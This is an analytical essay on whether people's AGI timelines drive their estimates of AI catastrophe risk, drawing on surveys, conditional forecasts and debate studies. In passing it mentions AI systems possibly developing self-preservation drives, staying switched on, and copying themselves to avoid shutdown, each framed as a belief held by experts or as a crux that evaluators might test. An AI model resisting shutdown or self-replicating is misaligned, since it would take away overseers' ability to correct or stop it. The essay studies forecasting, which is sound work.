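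The correlation between people's risk estimates for different hazards has several possible explanations. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it might reflect a belief that the world is fragile, in which case thinking one hazard more dangerous is a good reason to think the others are too. It might also reflect undue optimism or pessimism, and he thought it was impossible to tell these two explanations apart. He added that someone who expects AI to make biological and nuclear weapons more dangerous could have correlated risk estimates for all three because of AI alone.

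Differences in how forecasters use very small probabilities may also contribute. Some readily give estimates of one in a million, while others rarely go below 1%. Grilo found seven forecasts of exactly zero for AI extinction and ten for nuclear extinction, and superforecasters made most of the zero forecasts for each risk. These differences will make estimates correlate across any set of unlikely disasters, even among equally pessimistic people. If the correlation was calculated across all participants, group differences also add to it, because experts gave higher risk estimates than superforecasters for more than one hazard.

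A sharper test would correlate AGI timelines with nuclear risk estimates within one group. If pessimism explains the link between timelines and AI risk estimates, people with shorter timelines should also give higher estimates of nuclear risk, and this correlation should be about as strong as the one with AI risk estimates. It should be much weaker if timelines influence AI risk estimates directly. Researchers could run this test on the tournament's superforecasters, although few of them gave AGI dates.

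Some findings count against general pessimism as an explanation. Karger said that in the 2023 project, the concerned participants were much more confident than the sceptics that people's wellbeing would be high if powerful AI did not cause extinction. A gloomy temperament should have lowered their expectations for that future as well. When asked about severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, the two groups gave similar probabilities, 40% for the concerned participants and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics therefore weren't especially hopeful about AI in the long run. However, these findings compare the two groups, and temperament might still explain differences between members of the same group.

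The main tournament also gives little support to the idea that a disposition such as pessimism affects every forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events are too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. If so, pessimism could still influence forecasts for 2100. It could also influence forecasts of when AGI will arrive, especially if the dates are decades away, but less so for someone who expects AGI within three years and will soon find out whether they were right.

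### Two views of AI in Field's survey

Field found that beliefs among the AI experts he surveyed formed two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. Experts in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

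How a person conceives of AI could influence both their timeline and their risk estimate, but Field didn't ask when respondents expected AGI. The closest substitute is a statement that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, since someone who agrees will probably expect AGI sooner. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 3.57 among safety researchers and 2.40 among academics, a gap of about one standard deviation. Although this timeline-related belief clearly separated the professions, it is not among the five beliefs about danger that Field singled out as having the strongest correlations. The sample included so few safety researchers that this pattern is suggestive at most.

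Familiarity with the AI safety literature may explain some of the clustering. Field asked respondents about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had at most heard of the term. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Similarly, only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

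Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried, or safety researchers may know the terms and hold the beliefs because of where they work. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. Their similar answers could reflect that programme as much as the profession.

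The survey included a small experiment on this question, in which Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned afterwards, but Field could not show that the readings had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years in a research community might do, so the result is better evidence of how stable the beliefs are than of where they came from.

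Selection may have shaped this sample too. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, which is partly why he split the results by occupation. The split prevents a surplus of safety researchers from distorting the overall averages, but it can't correct for unusually worried academics being more likely to reply.

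### Worry that shortens timelines, and group norms

The influence could also run from risk estimates to timelines. Someone who comes to fear AI may start to follow new models closely, spend time with people who expect rapid progress, and come to expect AGI sooner. Or they may find an early date easier to believe because it justifies the urgency they already feel. A single survey can't distinguish this from timelines influencing risk estimates, because a correlation is the same whichever variable is the cause.

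Groups may also shape their members' beliefs after they join. If a safety organisation treats 2033 as the normal forecast for AGI and 25% as the normal estimate of catastrophe, new members may move towards both numbers. Any remaining differences between colleagues would have personal causes, which need not be the same for the two beliefs. If this explanation is right, the two forecasts should correlate strongly between groups and weakly within them, and members' answers should cluster tightly around their group's norm.

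The safety leaders' timelines were similar, as this prediction implies, but their risk estimates varied widely. A norm could explain the similar timelines, but so could selection or attention to the same evidence about AI progress. Any norm about the level of risk must be very loose.

Some direct evidence suggests that forecasters give weight to their peers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their risk estimates would change if various events happened by 2030. One of the most informative events for each side was a change of mind among its peers, meaning alignment researchers for the concerned participants and superforecasters for the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters themselves. Neither side would respond nearly as much to the other side's experts changing their views. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect those they trust to change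 their minds only if surprising new information appears. Conformity is another possible reason, and their data can't separate the two.

Worried people may also overestimate how widely others share their concern. In the tournament, strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. This could be because they mostly talked to people who agreed with them, but it may also reflect the common tendency to assume that others think as we do.

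The reader who objected to the summit invitations also complained that the organisers had promoted memos by prominent people before polling attendees. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most visible, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The dispute was mainly about whether the field should spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, so it has little bearing on timelines, but it shows how hard it is to separate what participants thought on arrival from what the group encouraged them to think.

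### What each level can show about causation

Comparing colleagues removes the effect of anything they share, so a correlation among them must come from something that differs between them. Their timelines may influence their risk estimates, their risk estimates may influence their timelines, or temperament may affect both.

Comparing people within a group can mislead if their beliefs helped determine who joined. In the example with 400 people, the correlation was zero in the whole population but +0.5 among members. If groups instead shape their members' beliefs, comparing within groups can correct a misleading overall correlation. In the earlier example with three groups of forecasters, the correlation across everyone was −0.40 even though there was none within any group. If group norms had produced the differences between the group averages, the zero correlation within groups would be the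 better guide to whether timeline forecasts influence risk forecasts.

Comparisons between groups cover the full range of timelines, from people who expect AGI in a few years to people who doubt it will come this century. Over that range, an effect of timelines on risk estimates that is too small to notice among like-minded colleagues could produce a large difference. But AI experts and superforecasters also differ in training, social circle, trust in theoretical arguments and experience with small probabilities. Any of these could explain the single difference in average risk estimates between the two groups. Adding a few more groups would help little, because there would still be about as many possible explanations as groups.

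To test for a suspected shared cause, one could measure the correlation between timelines and risk estimates separately among tournament experts who had attended an effective altruism meetup and those who had not. If the correlation disappeared in both subgroups, the movement's influence, or whatever draws people to it, would be a likely explanation for the original correlation. The tournament had too few AI experts for this analysis.

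Surveying people before they choose a field would show whether their beliefs or their membership in the field came first. Researchers could ask computer science students for their AI timelines and risk estimates, then ask again several years later, when some of them work on AI safety. If the future safety researchers already had shorter timelines and higher risk estimates as students, selection would explain at least part of the gap. If they had started out no different from their classmates, the gap must have developed later. Neither result would settle whether timelines influence risk estimates, because a student's temperament or earlier reading could have shaped both forecasts.

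## Forecasts of risk conditional on faster or slower AI progress

Asking the same person about risk twice, once supposing that AI progress is slow and once supposing that it is rapid, holds that person's temperament and background fixed. The difference between the two answers shows how the person thinks risk varies with the pace of progress.

Asking people to forecast risk under both slow and rapid AI progress can show how much their forecasts depend on pace, which a correlation across people can't measure. Suppose one person expects slow progress and gives a risk of 4%, while another expects rapid progress and gives 12%. The second forecast may be higher because of the faster timeline, a gloomier outlook, or a broader definition of catastrophe. If the first person's conditional forecasts are 4% for slow progress and 5% for rapid, and the second person's are 11% and 12%, pace accounts for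 about one point of the eight-point gap. Conditional forecasts can also reveal a link between pace and risk that a correlation misses because everyone in the group has a similar timeline.

### The expert panel's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asked for forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The forecasts were conditional on either slow or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Karger and colleagues, who used the same scenarios in their study of economic forecasts, summarise them. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review like a good PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years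 of research to months or days. Both scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio | With no supposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 5% |

The ratio of risk under rapid progress to risk under slow progress falls as the end date moves from 2030 to 2050, but then stays at five. If rapid progress only brought the same danger forward, the ratio would keep falling towards 1, because a world with slow progress would eventually face that danger too. The typical expert therefore seems to expect a slow start to leave the world safer for the rest of the century.

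Part of the ratio still comes from the arithmetic link between timelines and risk. Suppose experts think a world with slow progress has a 60% chance of reaching AGI by 2100, typically around 2060, while a world with rapid progress is certain to reach it around 2030. The higher chance of AGI multiplies the risk by 1.67. If the danger is the same in every year after AGI, 70 years of exposure instead of 40 multiplies it by another 1.75. Together these give a factor of 2.9, so a belief that fast progress is dangerous in itself would have to explain only the remaining factor of 1.7. If most of the danger comes in the first few years after AGI, the length of exposure matters little and the remaining factor is closer to 3. The survey doesn't show which of these assumptions experts would accept.

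Experts forecast a higher risk of catastrophe with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, and nearly all of the increase seems to come from AI. With rapid progress, they put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. If the 2% AI risk with slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is 6.7%, which again leaves about 5 points for other causes. This estimate is rough because it divides one median by another.

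Experts disagreed about whether risk from AI can be separated from risk from other causes. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. But labelling alone can't explain the forecasts for rapid progress, because it would move risk from other causes to AI without changing the total, and the total more than doubled.

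AI models also forecast higher risk when they assume faster progress. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that combines the risk forecasts of four leading models. Each model predicted the best AI system's score on a general index of capabilities six months later, then forecast risk assuming the score would be at the 75th percentile of that prediction. This assumption raised the combined forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. It is much milder than the panel's assumption, since it concerns half a year of somewhat better results. The models were also trained on what people write about AI risk, so their agreement with the experts adds little independent evidence.

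### Superforecasters and AI experts in 2022

The best conditional forecasts from superforecasters come from the survey that followed the 2022 tournament, in which participants assumed that AGI, or transformative AI (the milestone based on 15% economic growth), would exist by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with the forecasts that the same people had made in the tournament:

| Median forecast | 78 superforecasters | 21–23 AI experts |
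|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, no supposition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' median risk forecast for 2100 was 4.4 times as high when they assumed AGI, and the AI experts' was 3 times as high. Hadshar writes that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecasts.

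The wording of the questions makes this comparison unreliable. The tournament asked whether AI would cause extinction, but the later survey asked about human extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%, so some of them may have given the same answer they would have without the supposition. The AI experts' 6% has a similar problem because it equals the any-cause median that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for the tournament's experts in all fields.

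The survey also differed from the tournament in ways unrelated to AGI. It ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Unlike in the tournament, participants answered alone and without a reward for accuracy.

Even if the quadrupling is real, it need not mean superforecasters think early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, according to Hadshar. If AI could cause extinction this century only when AGI arrived by 2070, assuming AGI by then would multiply their risk estimate by 1/0.13, or 7.7. For the AI experts, who gave AGI a 20% chance, the factor would be 5. Each group's observed increase is smaller than its factor, so this arithmetic alone could account for both increases. The panel's question is more informative because both of its scenarios allow AGI to arrive eventually.

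### Dividing a gap between groups

Conditional forecasts make it possible to estimate how much of a gap in risk comes from timelines. The standard method is the Kitagawa-Oaxaca decomposition. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 for comparing rates, such as death rates in populations with different age structures, and the economist Ronald Oaxaca developed a version for wage gaps in 1973. It separates a difference caused by the mix of categories from a difference inside the categories. Here the categories are scenarios. If p is the probability a person gives to rapid progress, R their risk given rapid progress, and S their risk given slow progress, then with only two scenarios:

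risk = p × R + (1 − p) × S

In the panel's median forecasts for 2100, the risk is 10% if progress is rapid (R) and 2% if it is not (S). Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should therefore put the overall risk at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. Raising that chance to 50% gives an overall risk of 6%. If R and S are held fixed, the overall risk must stay between 2% and 10%, so different beliefs about pace can change it at most fivefold.

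In practice, experts' beliefs about pace differ much less than that. Karger and colleagues report that in February 2026 the panel's median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and the middle half of experts gave it between 10% and 30%. If all experts agreed on the risk under rapid progress and under slow progress, and those were the only two possibilities, the middle half's overall risk forecasts would range from 2.8% to 4.4%. Disagreements about other things could easily obscure a difference that small, as in the earlier example based on McAleese's guess.

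The tournament's two groups differed by a factor of eight on extinction risk. Under the panel's conditional risks, they would have differed by at most a factor of five, even if one group were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. This comparison is loose because the panel's ratio is for the death of a tenth of humanity, and the ratio for extinction could be larger. Progress could also be slower than in the panel's slow scenario, so a person who expects AI to stall might give a risk below 2%.

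When two groups differ in both their timelines and their conditional risks, the gap has three parts:

gap = (difference in p × average of R − S) + (average p × difference in R) + (average of 1 − p × difference in S)

The first part comes from timelines, and the other two come from expecting different risks given the same timeline. The 2022 figures can go into this formula if p is the chance of AGI by 2070, R the risk given AGI by then, and S the risk otherwise. The survey did not ask for S, but one can work it out from the other answers:

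| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2070 (p) | 13% | 20% |
| Risk given AGI by 2070 (R) | 1% | 6% |
| Implied risk otherwise (S) | 0.11% | 1% |
| Overall risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |

The AI experts' and superforecasters' overall risk forecasts differ by about 1.78 percentage points. Different timelines account for 0.07 × 2.95, or 0.21 points, which is 12% of the gap. The other 88% comes from the different risks the groups expect given the same answer about AGI. If the superforecasters had adopted the AI experts' probability of AGI but kept their own conditional risks, their overall risk would have risen only from 0.225% to 0.29%.

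The 12% depends on the convention of averaging the two groups' values of R − S. Timelines would account for 3.5% of the gap using only the superforecasters' values and 20% using only the AI experts' values. These percentages are probably too high, because the conditional question leaves the cause unspecified and R therefore includes some risk unrelated to AI.

Dividing the future at a single date has the opposite effect. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 and one who expects it in 2065 both place it before 2070. If the first gives a higher risk because they expect AGI sooner, the formula counts that as a difference in R. Asking for the risk given AGI in each decade would reduce this problem.

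In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, which brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI risk, the sceptics thought powerful AI by 2100 was slightly more likely than the concerned participants did. The difference in timelines would therefore slightly reduce the gap between the two groups' risk forecasts.

### Disagreement about growth and employment

Karger and colleagues made a more detailed calculation for economic forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists and 52 AI experts, who worked at AI companies or on AI policy, for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The same people forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both with and without assuming rapid progress. They gave central, high and low forecasts for each outcome, so the researchers could fit a bell curve to each person's uncertainty. The researchers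 then calculated what each person's answers implied they expected if progress is not rapid.

The method divides the total variance of the forecasts into four parts. In an invented example from the study's appendix, Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. Their disagreement about the chance of rapid progress makes up 11% of the total variance, and their disagreement about growth in a given scenario makes up 3%. Most of the rest is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The method can therefore attribute most of a disagreement to differing views about the pace of progress when the forecasts support that.

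The real answers had a very different pattern. These are the percentages for economists and AI experts combined:

| Source of variance | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 79.1% | 69.1% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 15.5% | 26.3% | 51.5% |
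| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Disagreement about pace is small for all five economic measures at both dates, with the two rows that concern the choice of scenario adding up to at most 5.4% in any column. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against the view, which they credit mainly to Cunningham, that people disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

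The design probably exaggerates the contrast. It combines slow and moderate progress into one category, so disagreement about which of the two to expect counts as disagreement about effects. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by then may still have very different ideas of what AI will be able to do in 2050, and this too counts as disagreement about effects. The analysis leaves out some answers, including 22% of the AI experts' forecasts of growth in 2030.

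Growth forecasts are only an analogy for catastrophe forecasts, partly because experts don't expect growth to differ much between the scenarios. Their median forecast of annual growth in 2050 was 2.9% unconditionally and 4.0% assuming rapid AI progress. When scenarios have such similar outcomes, disagreement about their probabilities can't add much variance to the forecasts. The panel's catastrophe forecasts differ fivefold between slow and rapid progress, so disagreement about the pace of progress could add more variance there.

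Another difference is that growth can take any value, so a forecaster can be uncertain about it within a scenario, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and each person gives a single probability. Those probabilities can differ by factors of thousands, while growth forecasts usually lie within a few percentage points of each other. Economists can also compare their growth forecasts with more than a century of data. Anyone with the panel's individual answers could still repeat the study's calculation for catastrophe.

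### When a supposition is also evidence

A person who supposes that AI progress is rapid may also infer that countries are racing each other or that regulation has failed. Either might be dangerous however fast AI progresses.

This could produce the panel's results even if the pace of progress had no effect on risk. Suppose half of all possible futures include a race between AI developers. Progress is rapid in 90% of the futures with a race and in 10% of those without one. The risk of catastrophe is 11% with a race and 1% without, whatever the pace. Someone who assumes rapid progress should then think a race 90% likely and put the risk at 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%. Someone who assumes slow progress should put it at 2%. These match the panel's medians for 2100, yet in this example slowing AI down while leaving the race in place would not reduce the risk.

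The experts' forecasts of cybercrime suggest that they treated rapid AI progress by 2030 as evidence about the path the world is already on. The median expert expected Americans to report losses of $46 billion to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The forecasts already differed for 2026, at $25 billion and $31 billion, even though the survey took place in the middle of that year. Faster progress in the second half of 2026 might cause a little of this difference, but the rest must come from what the experts inferred about the current path.

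Assuming rapid progress can also lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk. The scenarios count a capability as achieved only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional, so a forecaster might conclude that developers in the rapid scenario have become good at making AI do what they want.

This objection weakens the conditional forecasts as evidence that fast progress is dangerous, but much less as evidence that people connect their beliefs about pace and risk. In the race example, someone who learned only that progress would be rapid should still raise their risk estimate, because a race would now seem more likely. But people seldom learn about pace alone. If an unexpected discovery sped up progress without more racing, the same person would have no reason to change their estimate. Researchers could separate these cases by stating the cause in the question. For example, they could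 ask for the risk if a technical breakthrough makes progress rapid while laws and competition develop as the forecaster already expects.

### Contrasts, medians and scenario probabilities

Asking one person about both scenarios may also create part of the difference. A respondent who sees slow and rapid progress side by side can easily guess that the answers are supposed to differ, and may give 2% and 10% without having connected pace and risk before. Assigning each respondent one scenario at random would avoid this, but researchers could then estimate only the average difference and not each person's.

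The assumed speed of AI progress changed some of the experts' forecasts more than others. Their cybercrime forecast for 2031 was about 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow, while their implied risk of a catastrophe from other causes hardly changed. Either they have distinct views about each outcome, or they exaggerate more easily when no past figures limit them. The 2022 comparison is less open to the objection that participants exaggerated the contrast, because they gave their original forecasts before they saw the conditional questions. Still, superforecasters gave the same medians, 1% and 3%, whether they assumed AGI or transformative AI, although they thought AGI by 2070 was more than three times as likely as transformative AI. This looks more like rounding to a convenient small number than a considered view of each scenario.

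Medians can mislead too, because the median person in one scenario may not be the median person in the other. If three experts gave risks of 1%, 2% and 10% for slow progress, and 10%, 2% and 12% respectively for rapid progress, the median would rise fivefold, from 2% to 10%. Yet the second expert's estimate would not change, and the third's would rise by only a fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated a ratio for each person for AI's share of total risk, and could do the same for rapid and slow progress.

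For the same reason, the formula for combining scenarios holds exactly for each consistent individual, and for a group's averages if each person's conditional forecast is weighted by the probability they give that scenario. It may not hold for medians, though the panel's medians are compatible with it. In February the median expert put about 24% on slow progress and 20% on rapid, leaving 56% for moderate progress. To reach the overall forecast of 5% by 2100, the risk given moderate progress would have to be about 4.5%, which is plausible because it lies between the slow and rapid figures.

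When the panel first asked about the scenarios in 2025, it asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the actual level of progress. This is different from asking how likely each scenario was, but the Forecasting Research Institute announced the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a "23% chance".

Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is sure that a fifth of panellists will choose "rapid" should answer 20%. An expert who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that everyone will choose it, and that otherwise no one will, might also answer 20%. The first expert is sure the panel will decide that progress was not rapid, while the second sees a 20% chance that it will decide progress was rapid. The question's designers explained that having panellists judge the outcome lets them reward accurate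 forecasts of something otherwise hard to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute later changed its description to refer to the share of panellists.

Critics also argued that the slow scenario includes too much progress to be the lowest option. The designers replied that it covers anything slower, because respondents choose the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached it. For a forecaster who thinks so, the panel's question compares a near halt in AI development with AI that surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. For one who considers the slow scenario ambitious, the difference in pace is much smaller. A fivefold increase in risk therefore doesn't translate into a fixed amount of risk for each year AGI comes sooner.

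## Changes in the two forecasts over time and after debate

If timelines influence risk estimates, people who come to expect AGI sooner should tend to raise their risk estimates. To test this, researchers would ask the same people for both forecasts at least twice and compare the changes. Unlike a comparison between colleagues, this removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same, such as temperament or training.

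### Differences among people and changes within a person

People who run regularly tend to have slower resting heartbeats than people who don't, but anyone's heart beats faster during a run. Running is therefore associated with a slower heartbeat in comparisons between people, and with a faster one in comparisons of the same person at different times.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that differences among people follow the same pattern as changes within each person only if everyone follows the same process and that process stays the same over time. Statisticians call such processes ergodic. AI forecasts probably meet neither condition. Superforecasters may connect timelines to risk differently from safety researchers, and each year's AI news changes many people's forecasts at once.

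In 2018, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus used six sets of psychological data to test how well group findings describe individuals. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes one of their more striking results. Across people, fear and avoidance were always positively correlated, so more fearful people avoided more. Within individuals, the correlation varied widely. Some people showed none, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

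For AI forecasts, one can write a person's risk estimate at any moment as:

risk = personal baseline + b × timeline + effect of current events + error

Subtracting the first answer from the second removes the personal baseline:

change in risk = b × change in timeline + effect of new events + change in error

McAleese guesses that b is −1 percentage point per year, so someone whose timeline shortens by five years should raise their risk estimate by five percentage points. The other two terms can hide this relationship. For example, a new safety law might lower everyone's risk estimate at the same time as a new AI model shortens everyone's timeline. Temporary alarm can also shift both answers at once, as it can in a single survey.

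Changes in forecasts are also harder to measure reliably than the forecasts themselves. If each set of answers has a reliability of 0.6, and people's first and second answers correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the change is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If this holds for both forecasts, a true correlation of −0.50 between the changes will appear as −0.10. A study would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

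### AI researchers from 2016 to 2023

The largest recorded shift in timelines came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues report these results for questions they asked in both years:

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply: 50% year | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation automatable: 50% year | 2164 | 2116 |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment: median (mean) | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
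| The same outcome through loss of control: median (mean) | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines that do every task: mean | 14% | 9% |
| AI vastly better than people within two years of such machines: median | 10% | 10% |

Timelines shortened by 13 years or more, but the median risk estimates stayed the same. Of the three mean risk estimates, one rose slightly and two fell. The means are a more sensitive test, because many people round to 5% or 10% and a modest change in opinion might not shift the median. If McAleese's guess is right, a 13-year shift should have raised the means by about 13 points. The mean for extinction or disempowerment rose by half a point, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +4. Shorter timelines are therefore very unlikely to have raised it by 13 points unless something else lowered people's estimates at the same time.

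Other events may well have affected the risk forecasts. Grace and colleagues point out that two widely publicised open letters about AI safety appeared in 2023, and that the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union made their first moves towards regulation that year. A researcher might have concluded that AGI would come sooner but that governments would handle it better, and so left their risk estimate unchanged.

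The questions in the table have no end date, so earlier AGI dates do not arithmetically raise the risk estimates. Forecasters would raise their estimates only if they believed that earlier AGI is more dangerous. The last row is relevant to one version of that belief, Kokotajlo's view that if AGI is easy to build, it will arrive both earlier and more abruptly. The researchers moved their AGI dates earlier but did not come to expect a faster takeoff.

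These are still comparisons between two sets of people, authors at two conferences in the 2022 survey and authors at six venues in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider recruitment probably matters little. A more serious problem is that individuals' answers aren't matched across the two surveys. Suppose half of all researchers shortened their timelines by 26 years and raised their risk estimates by 10 points, while the other half kept their timelines and lowered their risk estimates by 10 points. The averages would show a 13-year shift and no change in risk, even though the changes in the two forecasts would have a perfect negative correlation across researchers.

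The questions also changed. The 2023 survey added some about the traits of future AI systems and about other possible harms, which may have changed how some people thought about the subject. It also introduced the version of the extinction question that asks about the next 100 years, so that version has no earlier figure for comparison. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so many of the dates and risk estimates came from different people. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023.

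An earlier survey suggests that the two forecasts can change at different times. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports answers that AI researchers gave mainly in autumn 2019. Their combined forecast put human-level machine intelligence at 2060, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. By 2022 the date was again 2060, but the median risk was 5%. The date later moved to 2047, while the median risk stayed at 5%. However, the 2019 milestone was easier, since it required machines to beat the median worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks.

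Unlike the later surveys, Zhang and colleagues also recontacted earlier respondents. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey, received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's date for a 50% chance of machines that can do every task moved from 2062 to 2076, a shift that was not statistically significant. A comparison of the full 2016 sample with researchers newly recruited in 2019, which used a different milestone, showed almost no change, from 2058 to 2060. Separate samples can therefore give a different impression from repeated answers, although chance and the different milestones could explain this case.

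The 2019 survey also asked about the long-run impact of human-level AI, but the main risk result pools the recontacted researchers with the new ones, 373 people in total, so it doesn't show whether the people who moved their AGI forecasts later also became less worried. Even an analysis that matched each person's answers across the two surveys would be imprecise. With 49 people, an observed correlation of −0.25 between the changes in the two forecasts would have a 95% interval from −0.50 to +0.03.

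### The expert panel's repeated question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to measuring change because the same people answer repeatedly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first wave, nine months earlier, on how important AI will be by 2040 on the ten-point scale of technological importance. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups by about half. The public's average changed by only 0.07.

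Although the average changes were small, about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by that much. If the same people had also given catastrophe forecasts both times, one could check whether those who came to expect more from AI had become more worried than those who came to expect less.

Answers to the question about AI's importance partly reflect timelines, because someone who comes to expect AGI in 2035 instead of 2045 should expect a larger impact by 2040. They also reflect how much a person thinks AGI would change society. The scale does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so the answers are not risk forecasts. Superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's importance more than experts did, but they were also the more optimistic group.

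The panel answered the catastrophe question, including the slow and rapid scenarios, in May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. No second round of catastrophe forecasts from the same people appears to have been published. The panel gave its AGI dates only a month before its catastrophe forecasts, so repeating both questions would show how each person's two forecasts had changed. With 264 people answering each time, the correlation between those changes would have a margin of error of about ±0.12. That would be enough to detect a moderately strong correlation, but not one that unreliable answers had weakened to −0.10.

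### Eight weeks of debate in 2023

In their 2023 project on AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to change participants' minds, or at least to find out what would change them. They had 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants read background material, debate online and meet in pairs by video call every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

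The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, not counting one increase that only corrected a typing error, and four lowered them.

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the response of governments and the public to AI. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had come to expect AI takeover instead of outright catastrophe, and one gave no explanation. Nobody reported expecting AGI later as a reason. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, which if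 anything was a reason to expect faster progress. The participants' explanations support the idea that policy news also held down the AI researchers' risk estimates that year.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events before 2030 would change participants' minds, and called questions about such events cruxes. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the concerned participants would become less worried if none did. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

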